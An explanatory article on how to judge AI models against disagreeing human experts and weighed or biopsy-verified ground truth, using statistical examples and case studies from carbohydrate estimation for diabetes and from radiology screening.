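In the harder simulations, the model still outscored the annotators in 46 of 54 combinations of settings. In all eight exceptions it lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of them its answers were also partly random. Giving the annotators different thresholds for a positive call helped the model, because it learned a threshold between theirs. A position halfway between two people is closer to each of them than they are to each other, whether or not it is closer to the truth. Human agreement is therefore not a ceiling on a model's score, but a model that exceeds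 it is not necessarily more accurate than people.

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any system can predict their labels. If 70% of annotators would call a case positive, no system can match a randomly chosen annotator on that case more than 70% of the time. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tried to estimate this limit for short texts, each labelled for emotion by about three people. The estimated share of a classifier's errors that no system could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. The only estimate that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% were unavoidable. The limit applies to predicting a labeller's answer, so on questions that have a correct answer, a system can be right more often than it can match a labeller.

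*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* uses agreement to set an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy instead. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is more likely to be right when the other is, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of their average agreement. For the two experts who agree on 82% of cases, the bound is 90.6%, just above their true accuracy of 90%.

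The paper compares this bound with a lower bound on the model's accuracy, which is the rate at which the model matches the panel. If the model's lower bound is higher, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' bound was 87.9% and the best model matched the panel 91.9% of the time. On judging whether a film review was positive or negative, the figures were 93.9% and 97.1%. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, the annotators' bound was 66.0% and the best model reached only 59.1%.

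The lower bound assumes that the model doesn't tend to repeat the panel's mistakes. The authors checked this assumption on images in which people had to pick the most common shape. When the human majority was wrong, the weaker of two models gave the right answer 58% of the time and the stronger one about 90%. But those models had learned from computer-generated images with known contents, whereas a model trained on experts' labels can learn the experts' mistakes. If a panel is wrong on a fifth of cases and the model copies all its answers, the model agrees with the panel 100% of the time but is right only 80% of the time.

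### Cases on which the experts are split

A poor model can also score as well as an expert when the labels are uncertain. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a coin toss in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. Suppose that on each of 100 X-rays, 60% of radiologists would give the majority answer. Another radiologist should match the majority on about 60 of them, and someone tossing a coin should match it on about 50. The radiologist's chance of matching 80 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. If 90% of radiologists would give the majority answer, that chance is about 99%.

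Elangovan and colleagues compared this with real readings of 500 chest X-rays. The majority verdict of five radiologists served as the label, and three other radiologists and four AI models, all since superseded, were scored against it. One of the tasks was to say whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. The results for the radiologists and two of the models were:

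| Split among the five labellers | X-rays | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The radiologists outscored the models by 26 points where the labellers were unanimous, but by only 5 to 7 points where the labellers split 3 to 2. On F1, the models were slightly ahead on the 3-to-2 cases. On a test set made up mostly of such cases, the models would have appeared to find devices about as well as a radiologist.

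For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3 had similar overall F1 scores, at 0.68 and 0.66. On the X-rays where all five labellers agreed, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. This gap is less certain than the one for support devices, because only about 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement and giving most weight to the cases where agreement is high. This protects an evaluator from uncertain labels but not from errors the experts share. If all five labellers make the same mistake, their answer is treated as certain, and a model that avoids the mistake is marked wrong on one of the most heavily weighted cases.

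They also discuss Richie and colleagues, arguing that chance can easily put a model ahead of people when the labels are uncertain. That is a fair warning about small test sets, but chance can't explain a lead averaged over 100 simulations. Consistency also gives a model an advantage on uncertain cases. If 60% of radiologists would give a certain answer, a model that always gives that answer will match the majority of a five-person panel about 68% of the time, more often than an individual radiologist would. Both good and poor models can therefore outscore people on contested cases, so scores on those cases do little to show which models are good.

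### Comparing an AI with an average

Many studies compare the AI with the average of several experts, and then set the result beside the disagreement between individual experts. This flatters the AI. Suppose five dietitians are unbiased and err independently, each with an SD of 10 g, and an AI is exactly as noisy as they are. The typical differences, as root mean squares, are:

| Comparison | Typical difference |
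|---|---|
| One dietitian and another | 14.1 g |
| The AI and one dietitian | 14.1 g |
| The AI and the average of all five | 11.0 g |
| A dietitian and the average of the other four | 11.2 g |
| A dietitian and the average of all five | 8.9 g |

The difference between two dietitians has a variance of 100 + 100, which gives an SD of 14.1 g. Averaging five dietitians cuts their variance to 100 ÷ 5 = 20, so the AI's difference from the average has a variance of only 100 + 20, or an SD of 11.0 g. An evaluator who compares the two SDs will conclude that the AI agrees with experts better than they agree with each other. An AI with an SD of 13.4 g, or 80% more variance than a dietitian, would still seem to be their equal.

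A fair comparison measures each dietitian against the average of the other four, and the AI against those same averages. Both then differ from these averages by 11.2 g. Including a dietitian's own estimate in the average favors the dietitian, who is then partly compared with themselves. Neither method corrects for a shared bias, because if all five dietitians estimate 15 g too low, their average is also 15 g too low.

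In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), sixteen trained annotators scored 1,200 figures from computer science papers on a scale from 1 to 10, with at least three people rating each figure. The best AI judge came within one point of the average rating on 93.4% of the figures. Two annotators came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time.

Deng and colleagues point out that these two agreement rates measure different things, and they warn against reading the AI's much higher rate as superhuman. Someone who gave every figure 8.13 without looking at it would have come within one point of the average on 87.9% of them, because most published figures get a score near 8.

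Comparing each annotator with the average of the others is fairer, but a constant score still agreed with the panel better than a typical annotator did. An annotator's score was 0.70 points from the others' average, while the constant 8.13, chosen without looking at the figures, was 0.57 points from the full average. The best AI was 0.42 points from the full average. The constant has no noise, but it can't tell a good figure from a bad one, which is the whole task. The AI could do so to some extent, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average ratings, a measure that is undefined for a constant.

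### How the panel changes the verdict

The usual way to combine experts' answers to a yes-or-no question is a majority vote, but the result can change with the choice of experts. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, five specialists each read all 604 recordings of brain activity, which allows ten different panels of three. Depending on the panel, the majority identified electrographic status epilepticus in between 4 and 18 recordings.

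The specialists seem to have used very different thresholds. A majority of the full group identified eight cases. The specialist who caught the fewest of these raised no false alarms, while one who caught all eight also flagged 14% of the other recordings. A panel that includes the second specialist but not the first will tend to find more cases.

The overall agreement rate shows little of this. At least 80% of the reviewers gave the same answer on 582 of the 604 recordings, but nearly all of those were clear negatives and only two were clear positives. The reviewers were much more divided over the other six recordings that a majority of the full group judged positive.

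The AI typically caught 71% of the cases identified by the panels of three, compared with 50% for specialists who were not on the panel. It also raised more false alarms, with a specificity (the share of negative cases it correctly did not flag) of 93.9%, compared with 98.4% for the specialists. It might have been finding seizures that the specialists missed, or it might just have flagged recordings more readily. Each panel had about ten positive cases, so a single recording changes the share of cases caught by about ten points.

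Follow-up records might have shown who was right, but the researchers had none. Some of the researchers also work for Ceribell, which makes the AI. The most informative result is probably from the 582 recordings on which the reviewers largely agreed. The AI detected both positive cases in that group and raised 28 false alarms.

### Estimating each rater's error without the truth

With three or more raters, it is sometimes possible to work out how much each one errs without knowing any correct answers. If the differences between two raters have a variance of 50, each rater might contribute 25, or one might contribute all of it. A third rater makes the equations solvable. This is the idea behind Grubbs estimators, named after the statistician Frank Grubbs. If V is the variance of the differences between two raters, then:

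A's error variance = (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC) ÷ 2

The method can be tested on the perfect AI and two of the dietitians who read 15 g low with an SD of 5 g. The differences between the AI and either dietitian have a variance of 25, all of it from the dietitian, and the differences between the two dietitians have a variance of 50. The AI's error variance is therefore (25 + 25 − 50) ÷ 2 = 0, and each dietitian's is (25 + 50 − 25) ÷ 2 = 25. The method correctly shows that the AI is free of noise, although the AI failed the IEC. It can't show who is biased, because the constant 15 g gap between the AI and the dietitians is equally consistent with an AI that always reads 15 g high.

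The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose three raters all have an SD of 10 g, but two of them trained together and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Because those two agree more closely, their estimated SDs are only 6.3 g each, while the third rater's is 12.6 g. If the third rater is the AI, it looks twice as noisy as the experts only because it doesn't share their errors. If the AI learned from one expert's labels, the AI and that expert may be the two who look more precise than they are.

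Latent class models do a similar job for categories. They treat the correct category as unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain how often each pattern of answers occurs. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a well-known version in 1979. The calculation is short if each rater is equally accurate on positive and negative cases. Each rater then has a value c, equal to (2 × accuracy) − 1. If two raters' errors are independent, (2 × agreement rate) − 1 equals the product of their c values.

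Suppose two experts agree on 82% of cases, and an AI agrees with each of them on 88.4%. The products of their c values are 0.64 for the two experts and 0.768 for the AI with either expert. The AI's c is then the square root of 0.768 × 0.768 ÷ 0.64, which is 0.96, so the AI is right 98% of the time. The same calculation gives 90% for each expert, so the disagreement rates alone are enough to show that the AI is more accurate than the experts.

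Now suppose both experts make the same mistakes on the same 10% of cases, and the AI is always right. The experts agree with each other on every case and with the AI on 90%. The calculation now gives the experts an accuracy of 100% and the AI 90%, when the experts are actually 90% accurate and the AI 100%.

The data may offer no way to detect this. The full model for three raters and a yes-or-no question has seven unknowns: how common the condition is, and each rater's error rate on positive and on negative cases. The data also contain seven independent numbers, since the shares of the eight possible answer patterns must add up to 100%. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven, leaving none to test whether the errors were independent.

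Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NGSE-Corr*, drop the independence assumption for software that measures something in a medical scan. Different programs often process the same scan, so its noise affects all of them. The method assumes that each program's measurement follows this rule:

measured value = slope × true value + bias + noise

It allows the noise to be correlated between programs. It also assumes that the unknown true values follow a distribution from a flexible family, then searches for the parameters that make the measurements most likely. Comparing three programs means estimating 16 parameters. It ranks the programs by their noise divided by their slope, because a program that responds only weakly to real changes would otherwise look too precise.

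Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated scans of 1,054 virtual men with prostate cancer, using three programs that measured how much of a radioactive drug each organ absorbed. The method picked the most precise program in 95 of 100 repeats with 50 patients, and every time with 200 patients. In one set of purely numerical tests, where the true values had a symmetric distribution, it found the most precise program only 75% of the time and the full ranking 53% of the time. This is probably because the method has to separate shared noise from real variation partly by the shape of the data. It assumes the noise is bell-shaped, and those true values were close to bell-shaped too.

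Shared bias remains a problem even when a method allows for correlated noise. Liu and colleagues state that their method evaluates precision "and not accuracy". If every true value were 15 units higher and every program's bias 15 units lower, the measurements would be the same. Only the limits the researchers set in advance on plausible values and biases can rule out such a shift.

Even so, these methods can be more useful than a poor reference standard. Liu and Jha (2026), in *Comparing evaluation of quantitative imaging methods*, ranked three simulated programs with one such method, NGSE-Corr, and by comparison with a reference standard. The reference standard ranked them better when it had little noise, but NGSE-Corr did better once the noise passed a certain level. The simulated standard had no bias, so the result may not apply to experts who all err in the same direction.

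A small amount of data with known true values can help with both problems. *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements for Evaluating Quantitative Imaging* (2026) combines patients' scans with such data, for example scans of a phantom (a test object with known contents). In simulations, this gave better rankings than the patients' scans alone. Known values also reveal shared bias, and a few may be enough. If a dietitian underestimates by 15 g on average, with an SD of 5 g, the average error over ten weighed meals will be about −15 g, with a standard error of 1.6 g.

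## Dietetics: estimates checked against weighed food

Researchers can weigh food and look up its composition, so they can compare an AI's estimates both with dietitians' estimates and with what was on the plate. Much of this research concerns type 1 diabetes. People with the disease take insulin when they eat and calculate the dose from the carbohydrate in the meal. If someone needs one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, an estimate that is 20 g too high leads to a dose that is two units too large.

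### An app that matched the dietitians

Researchers at the University of Bern built a smartphone app, GoCARB, to help with this calculation. The user puts a credit-card-sized card next to the plate and takes two photographs from different angles. The app identifies each food, estimates its volume and looks up its carbohydrate content. Vasiloglou, Mougiakakou and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation*, tested it on 54 meals from a hospital restaurant, each with three foods that didn't overlap, such as meat, pasta and courgette. They weighed every food and calculated its carbohydrate from the US Department of Agriculture's tables. Six dietitians, all with at least five years' experience of diabetes and carbohydrate counting, estimated the meals from the same photographs.

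The mean absolute error was 14.9 g for the dietitians and 14.8 g for the app. The dietitians agreed well with each other (ICC 0.86). The paper doesn't report how far the app's answers were from each dietitian's, which is needed to test whether the app and the dietitians are interchangeable. Still, a patient who switched from these dietitians to the app would have faced errors of about the same size on average, which is roughly what defenders of the expert-disagreement baseline want to know.

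Whether an error of 15 g is tolerable depends on its effect on blood glucose. Smart, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control*, served 31 young people lunches of 50, 60 and 70 g of carbohydrate on three consecutive days. Each took their usual insulin dose for 60 g with every lunch. For two and a half hours, their blood glucose did not differ significantly between the lunches. After that, it was up to 1.9 mmol/l higher with the 70 g lunch but stayed within international targets.

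In a second experiment, the group widened the range to 40 to 80 g, again with insulin for 60 g. This time the mismatch did harm. Diabetes on the Net reports that with a 20 g overestimate, 31% of the children had hypoglycaemia, or abnormally low blood glucose, two to three hours after eating. The 80 g meal left blood glucose too high.

Researchers have since treated 10 g as the margin within which an error does little harm. In Bern, the app did as well as the dietitians, but only 37% of its estimates and 35% of theirs fell within that margin.

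The 10 g figure is less certain than it looks, because a trial with 31 participants can easily miss a modest effect, and the 70 g lunch did have a small one. Neither experiment tested an error of 15 g, the average in Bern, which is between the error that seemed harmless and the larger one that was harmful.

The dietitians' figures may also slightly overstate their accuracy. The two percentages correspond to 19 and 20 of the 54 meals, which suggests that Vasiloglou and colleagues combined the six dietitians' estimates for each meal before counting. If they averaged the estimates, a patient who consulted only one dietitian would on average have got a less accurate estimate.

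The averages were equal, but the app and the dietitians made different mistakes. The app correctly gave all meat and fish zero carbohydrate, while the dietitians tended to add some, perhaps for a sauce or a thin crust. The app underestimated the carbohydrate in potatoes, chips and mash. Both underestimated broccoli. The dietitians had reason to, because carbohydrate-counting guidelines put a cup of vegetables at 5 g, but the American food tables give 11.2 g for a cup of cooked broccoli. A dietitian who judged the portion perfectly and applied the guideline would have counted less than half the carbohydrate, as would anyone else who had learned the same rule.

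### Joining a panel that barely agrees

Dietitians don't always agree as well as they did in Bern. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs*, O'Hara and colleagues (2025) asked seven dietitians in Ireland and the UK to estimate the energy, protein and carbohydrate in 38 photographed meals, with ChatGPT-4 as an eighth rater. The ICC across all eight raters was 0.67 for protein, 0.56 for energy and 0.31 for carbohydrate. Removing ChatGPT did not change these figures significantly, and the researchers concluded that it had performed comparably to the dietitians.

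It is tempting to read this as a pass, since adding the AI made the disagreement no worse. But a panel this inconsistent could absorb almost anyone. Imagine an eighth rater who ignores the photographs and gives every meal the same figure, equal to the dietitians' overall average. The ICC is roughly the average covariance between pairs of raters (how far their answers rise and fall together) divided by the average variance of their answers. Seven dietitians make 21 pairs. The new rater adds seven more pairs with a covariance of zero, which cuts the average covariance by a quarter, and also cuts the average variance by an eighth. If the dietitians alone had an ICC of 0.31, the new figure would be:

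0.31 × 0.75 ÷ 0.875 = 0.27

That is well inside the study's 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.49, so nobody would notice. Among the six dietitians in Bern, the same useless rater would have lowered the ICC from 0.86 to 0.72, below that study's lower bound of 0.78.

ChatGPT's carbohydrate estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the true values, so it did better than guessing the same value for every meal. But it was bad at judging portions. Each meal came in three sizes, which weighed 408, 581 and 798 g on average. ChatGPT's estimates averaged 431, 426 and 530 g, slightly lower for the medium meals than for the small ones. The comparison with the dietitians could hardly have revealed this, because the dietitians saw only the medium portions.

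The dietitians also worked under poor conditions. Three of the seven never estimated carbohydrate in their jobs, and only one ever worked from photographs. O'Hara and colleagues asked them for quick estimates without looking anything up, and the photographs had no reference card to show scale. An evaluator who set an AI's tolerance by this panel's disagreement would be basing it on people doing an unfamiliar task without their usual tools.

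The true values were available for all 38 meals because earlier researchers had weighed the food. But the paper compares only ChatGPT's estimates with these values, so readers can't tell whether the dietitians' estimates were any closer.

In *Using One-Shot Prompting of Non-Fine-Tuned Commercial Artificial Intelligence to Assess Nutrients*, Ji, Waki and colleagues checked both GPT-4o's and dietitians' estimates against weighed records of 22 Japanese meals. The model did poorly overall, but its ICC for fibre was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the dietitians. This comparison is more useful because both sets of estimates are judged against the weighed records, so a difference from the dietitians can count in the model's favour.

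### Scales for the dietitians, photographs for the chatbots

A comparison with experts is only fair if both sides get the same information. For *Comparison of Accuracy in the Evaluation of Nutritional Labels* (2025), Hsuan, Lee and colleagues bought eight boxed meals from 7-Eleven shops in Taiwan. Four dietitians took each meal apart, weighed the components and calculated the nutrients from official databases. Five chatbots estimated the same nutrients from photographs. The researchers compared all the results with the labels on the boxes.

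The dietitians' calorie figures averaged 99.5% of the label's. For carbohydrate, ChatGPT's estimates averaged 136% of the label's figure, and Copilot's averaged 39%. These figures are a poor basis for comparing human and machine judgement, because the dietitians knew how much rice was in the box and the chatbots had to guess.

The study is more informative about how much dietitians disagree when they have scales. Their coefficients of variation were:

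| Nutrient | Variation among the four dietitians |
|---|---|
| Energy | 5.6% |
| Carbohydrate | 11.1% |
| Protein | 14.3% |
| Saturated fat | 24.5% |
| Fat | 33.4% |
| Sodium | 40.2% |

Using these figures as tolerances would allow an AI the largest errors on the nutrients that experts find hardest to estimate. If the dietitians are right on average, an AI that underestimated the sodium in every meal by 40% would score 0 on the individual equivalence coefficient, the same as another dietitian. For energy, the largest constant error with that score is 5.6%. Yet a patient with kidney disease may care about sodium more than anything else on the label.

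Much of the dietitians' disagreement about sodium was random error. Their estimates averaged 92% of the labelled amount, so their individual errors must have largely cancelled out.

The carbohydrate figure is also a problem for the ground-truth baseline. For a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, an 11% variation is a standard deviation of nearly 7 g, which is much of the 10 g margin, even though these dietitians had weighed the food. After weighing, someone still has to decide which entry in the food tables matches the dish and how much oil or sauce it contains. Hsuan and colleagues assumed that their food labels were correct, but Diabetes on the Net mentions differences of up to 45% between the carbohydrate on a label and the amount in the product. Chemical analysis would be better, but food studies rarely use it.

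This uncertainty matters little when an app is wrong by 15 g, but it matters more as the errors get smaller. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* (Lian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems on 150 food items from Singapore's food stalls, restaurants, shops and homes. A dietitian calculated the reference values from weighed portions, whereas in Bern the dietitians had been compared with the app. ChatGPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 8.7 g and was within 10 g on 69% of the items. NutriDish, an app designed with Asian food in mind, had a mean absolute error of 5.9 g and was within 10 g on 81%. An error of 5.9 g is small enough that some of it could come from the reference values, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that weighing food and consulting a database is not a true gold standard.

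Those results are much better than the ones from Bern, but the test was also easier. It excluded soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauce, and on the composite meals that remained, NutriDish was within 10 g only 65% of the time. Many of the items were also small. Half contained between 26 and 44 g of carbohydrate, so answering "35 g" every time would have been within 10 g on at least half of them.

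An AI can also pass by being right only on average. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, gave four chatbots written descriptions of 124 meals and tested whether their answers were equivalent, within 5%, to values that three clinicians had calculated together. Only ChatGPT passed, while Gemini and DeepSeek were equivalent within 10%. Equivalence tests of this kind normally concern the average difference, so a chatbot can pass if its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, even though each error matters to a patient who takes insulin for one meal at a time.

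### The same photograph, 500 times

An app user usually asks once, and Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a blog post from April 2026, shows how much can depend on which number comes back. The author sent each of 13 meal photographs more than 500 times to each of four models, all since superseded. All 26,904 queries used the lowest randomness setting available and a prompt adapted from iAPS, an open-source system for automated insulin delivery.

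Five of the meals had reliable reference values, from packet labels or weighed portions. For these the author worked out how far each answer would have put the insulin dose off:

| Model | Median variation for the same photograph | Insulin error on the five meals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | Never more than 2 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | More than 2 units in 37% of queries |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | More than 2 units in 12% of queries |
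| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | More than 5 units in 12% of queries |

At one unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, two units correspond to the 20 g error that gave nearly a third of the children hypoglycaemia. Estimates varied most for a photograph of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers ranged from 55 to 484 g.

Claude's carbohydrate estimates for a cheese sandwich were consistent but wrong. The packet listed 20 g for each of the two slices of bread, and the cheese added almost nothing, so the total was about 40 g. Claude answered about 28 g in all 510 queries, with a variation of 0.3%. Both Gemini models also settled on about 28 g, while GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g. Repeating the question would have made a user more confident in Claude's answer, even though it was about 12 g too low every time. Claude's confidence scores did not correlate with its accuracy, and those of the other three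 models correlated only weakly with theirs.

A reader objected in the comments that the author should have asked people, especially people with diabetes, to make estimates from the same photographs. Without that comparison, the reader argued, nobody can conclude that the models are unsafe, because human estimates may be even less safe. The author replied that many studies had already shown that people estimate inaccurately, and that the danger lay in the spread of a single model's answers, which is generally wider than a person's and which the user never sees. People also tend to trust a model's answer without questioning it.

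Without human estimates, the test can't show that people with diabetes would be safer if they ignored the models, but it can show that some of the answers are dangerous. In one query, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate for a 34 g meal would have led to an insulin overdose of 11.3 units, which would be dangerous however badly people estimate.

The author's reply depends on how consistent people are, which the test did not measure. A person probably would not estimate the same paella at 55 g one day and 484 g the next, though it would be surprising if people varied by less than Claude's 2.4%. Settling this would require measuring people's intra-rater disagreement on the same photographs.

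The author advises users to ask three to five times and look at the spread. This captures only part of the variation, because a new photograph of the same meal can change the answer too. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, separated the two effects. They used 20 pairs of photographs, each showing one meal from two camera angles or with its dishes rearranged, and sent every photograph to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 60 times. For photographs A and B of the same meal:

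mean squared difference = (average answer to A − average answer to B)² + variance for A + variance for B

Suppose a model's answers average 60 g for one photograph and 68 g for the other, with an SD of 5 g for each. The mean squared difference between one answer to each photograph is 64 + 25 + 25 = 114, so the two answers typically differ by 10.7 g. If the user averages five answers to each photograph, each variance falls to 5 and the typical difference to 8.6 g. More queries would never bring it below 8 g, because the model's average answers to the two photographs differ by that amount.

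GPT-5.1, the newer model, varied more overall than GPT-4o. Its answers to a single photograph were about as consistent as GPT-4o's, but they changed more when the camera angle changed. Wang and colleagues suggest taking several photographs as well as asking several times. They didn't compare the answers with true values, so their study can't show whether either model was accurate. Claude's estimates for the cheese sandwich would have scored very well on their measure, because it covers only consistency.

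### Four apps that missed the fat

Apps can also agree with each other because they miss the same thing. In July 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) presented a test of the photo features in MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet. According to epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026), they photographed 102 meals from a controlled feeding study, whose kitchen weighs ingredients to a tenth of a gram, and compared the apps' estimates with values from food composition tables. The meals averaged 918 calories.

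All four apps underestimated calories, by an average of 250 to 345 per meal. Someone who logged three such meals a day would undercount by 750 to about 1,000 calories. The apps also underestimated fat by about 30 g, according to HealthDay (2026). At 9 calories per gram, that is 270 calories, which would explain most of the shortfall. Nutritional Outlook (2026) also attributes the shortfall largely to fat. Carbohydrate estimates were more accurate, and two of the apps had no significant carbohydrate error.

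No dietitians took part, so it is unclear how the apps would have compared with them. Oil and butter are hard to see in a photograph, and the Taiwanese dietitians disagreed about fat by a third even after weighing the food. Dietitians looking at the NIH photographs might have missed the same fat.

### Dietitians or patients?

Most people with type 1 diabetes estimate the carbohydrate in their meals themselves, so the relevant human error may be theirs rather than a dietitian's. *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* (2016), an earlier test of GoCARB, measured that error.

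 In this 2016 study, 19 adults with type 1 diabetes each estimated six meals from the Bern hospital restaurant, first on their own and then with the app. The 54 meals in the later comparison with dietitians seem to come from the same set, which allows a rough comparison:

| Who estimated | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Patients, looking at the plate | 27.9 g |
| Patients, leaving out one extreme estimator | 17.8 g |
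| Dietitians, from photographs | 14.9 g |
| GoCARB, in the study with dietitians | 14.8 g |
| GoCARB, in the patients' hands | 12.3 g |

One patient overestimated every meal, by 158 g on average, and excluding them lowers the group's error by 10 g. With that patient included, an app could be wrong by 25 g on average and still be more accurate than the patients.

*Carbohydrate Estimation Accuracy of Two Commercially Available Smartphone Applications* (2024) found a similar gap. The mean absolute error was 21 g for 53 people with type 1 diabetes, 13.1 g for the app SNAQ and 24 g for another app, Calorie Mama. The abstract gives p-values above 0.05 for SNAQ's lead, so chance may explain some of it. The errors are large relative to the meals, which averaged only about 30 g of carbohydrate, judging by the percentages in the abstract.

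The case for comparing an app with patients is that it would replace their own estimates. If someone's estimates are wrong by 21 g and an app's by 13 g, withholding the app because it misses the 10 g margin leaves that person with the larger error. There is also some direct evidence of benefit. Vasiloglou and colleagues cite a pilot trial in which 20 people used GoCARB for one period and managed without it for another. With the app, they spent less time with high blood glucose, and their glucose varied less. The trial was small, but it compared patients with themselves and measured the outcome they care about.

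But the average patient's accuracy is a poor guide to any particular patient's. In the 2016 study, 59% of the patients' own estimates were within 20 g, so some people probably count well enough to lose accuracy by switching to an app. Patients may also estimate better at home than in these studies, which used hospital meals they hadn't cooked. At home they often know the recipe or the brand, and a photograph may show neither. One of the blog's readers reported getting accurate answers from an AI by giving it the brand along with the picture.

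Dietitians are the right comparison for an app that would do their work. Vasiloglou and colleagues note that dietitians now often assess patients remotely from photographs of their meals. An app that took over this task should at least match them.

For some meals, neither comparison is right. The packet for the bread in the cheese sandwich listed the carbohydrate per slice, so anyone who read it could work out the 40 g without estimating.

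## Radiology: readings made before the truth is known

Radiologists report what a scan shows long before anyone knows whether they are right, and often nobody finds out. Researchers who test an AI on scans therefore have to choose a reference standard, which determines what counts as an AI error.

### From one reader to the patient's outcome

The easiest reference standard to obtain is one radiologist's report, which hospitals already store with the image. Any disagreement with that radiologist then counts as an AI error, even when the radiologist was wrong. In English breast screening, two readers (radiology's word for raters) examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In data from *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), when the first reader wanted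 to recall a woman who had attended screening before, the second reader disagreed 39% of the time. If the first reader's decisions were taken as the truth, the second reader would have missed 39% of the positive cases among these women.

When a panel is the standard, the AI makes an error whenever it disagrees with the panel's verdict. This hides any mistakes the panel's members share. The panel also usually sees the same image as the AI, so it can't correct for anything the image doesn't show. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* used two experts to label 300 MRI scans of the lower spine, with a third deciding when they disagreed. It called this arrangement "not optimal", even though the experts had 8 to 26 years of experience.

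A biopsy is stronger evidence, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. An AI error is then a reading that the tissue contradicts. But doctors take biopsies mainly from people whose scans look suspicious, so cancers that the radiologists overlooked never enter the comparison. This is called verification bias. Suppose 10 women in a screening programme have cancer. Radiologists recall seven of them, and biopsies confirm all seven. An AI reading the same mammograms flags six of those seven and also the three that the radiologists missed:

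| | Caught, of all 10 cancers | Caught, of the 7 that biopsy confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7 (70%) | 7 (100%) |
| AI | 9 (90%) | 6 (86%) |

The AI looks worse even though it is better, because its three extra finds either drop out of the study or, if the researchers assume that women without a biopsy are healthy, count as false alarms. Even recalled women don't always have a biopsy. *Optimising screening intervals and BI-RADS management pathways in ultrasound-based breast cancer screening*, a study from Shenzhen, reports that doctors followed many of them with further scans instead, and warns that an abnormality that looks stable on later scans is not confirmed to be benign.

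Follow-up reduces this problem by waiting to see who develops cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a UK study, counted cancers documented up to 39 months after the mammogram, slightly longer than the 36 months between UK screens. Some local databases had incomplete records of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screens after a negative result, so the researchers had to add known cases to match the national rate.

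An AI error now means clearing a woman who later turns out to have cancer, but the cancer may not have been visible, or even present, when she was screened. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reread the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%) and classed the other 37 as potentially missed. Deciding which interval cancers were reading errors therefore requires reading the mammograms again.

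An AI can look better or worse depending on whether its readings are checked against biopsy or follow-up. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same software on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening, the two versions' figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

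The strongest standard is what happens to the patient. An AI error is then advice that leaves patients worse off than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe this in a single patient, because nobody knows what would have happened after a different reading. Measuring it takes a trial, which gives only averages. Outcomes also don't show where the fault lay, since a bad one can come from the reading, from a doctor who ignored it or from the treatment. But weaker standards can miss a failure altogether. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) describes an older generation of software that American screening programmes adopted widely in the 1990s and 2000s after good laboratory results. The software did not turn out to benefit patients and may have harmed them.

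### What two readers agree about

Quinn and colleagues used records from 401,682 women screened at 22 English centres between 2012 and 2014. Two readers from a pool of 192 examined each mammogram and reported that they had not seen each other's decision. Disagreements went to arbitration. The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if doctors found it at that screen, at the next one or in between.

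| | First screen | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 86,287 | 315,395 |
| Both readers chose recall | 5,179 | 7,488 |
| Only one reader chose recall | 5,542 | 8,720 |
| Neither chose recall | 75,566 | 299,187 |
| Agreement, all women | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Agreement, women with cancer | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Kappa, all women | 0.62 | 0.62 |

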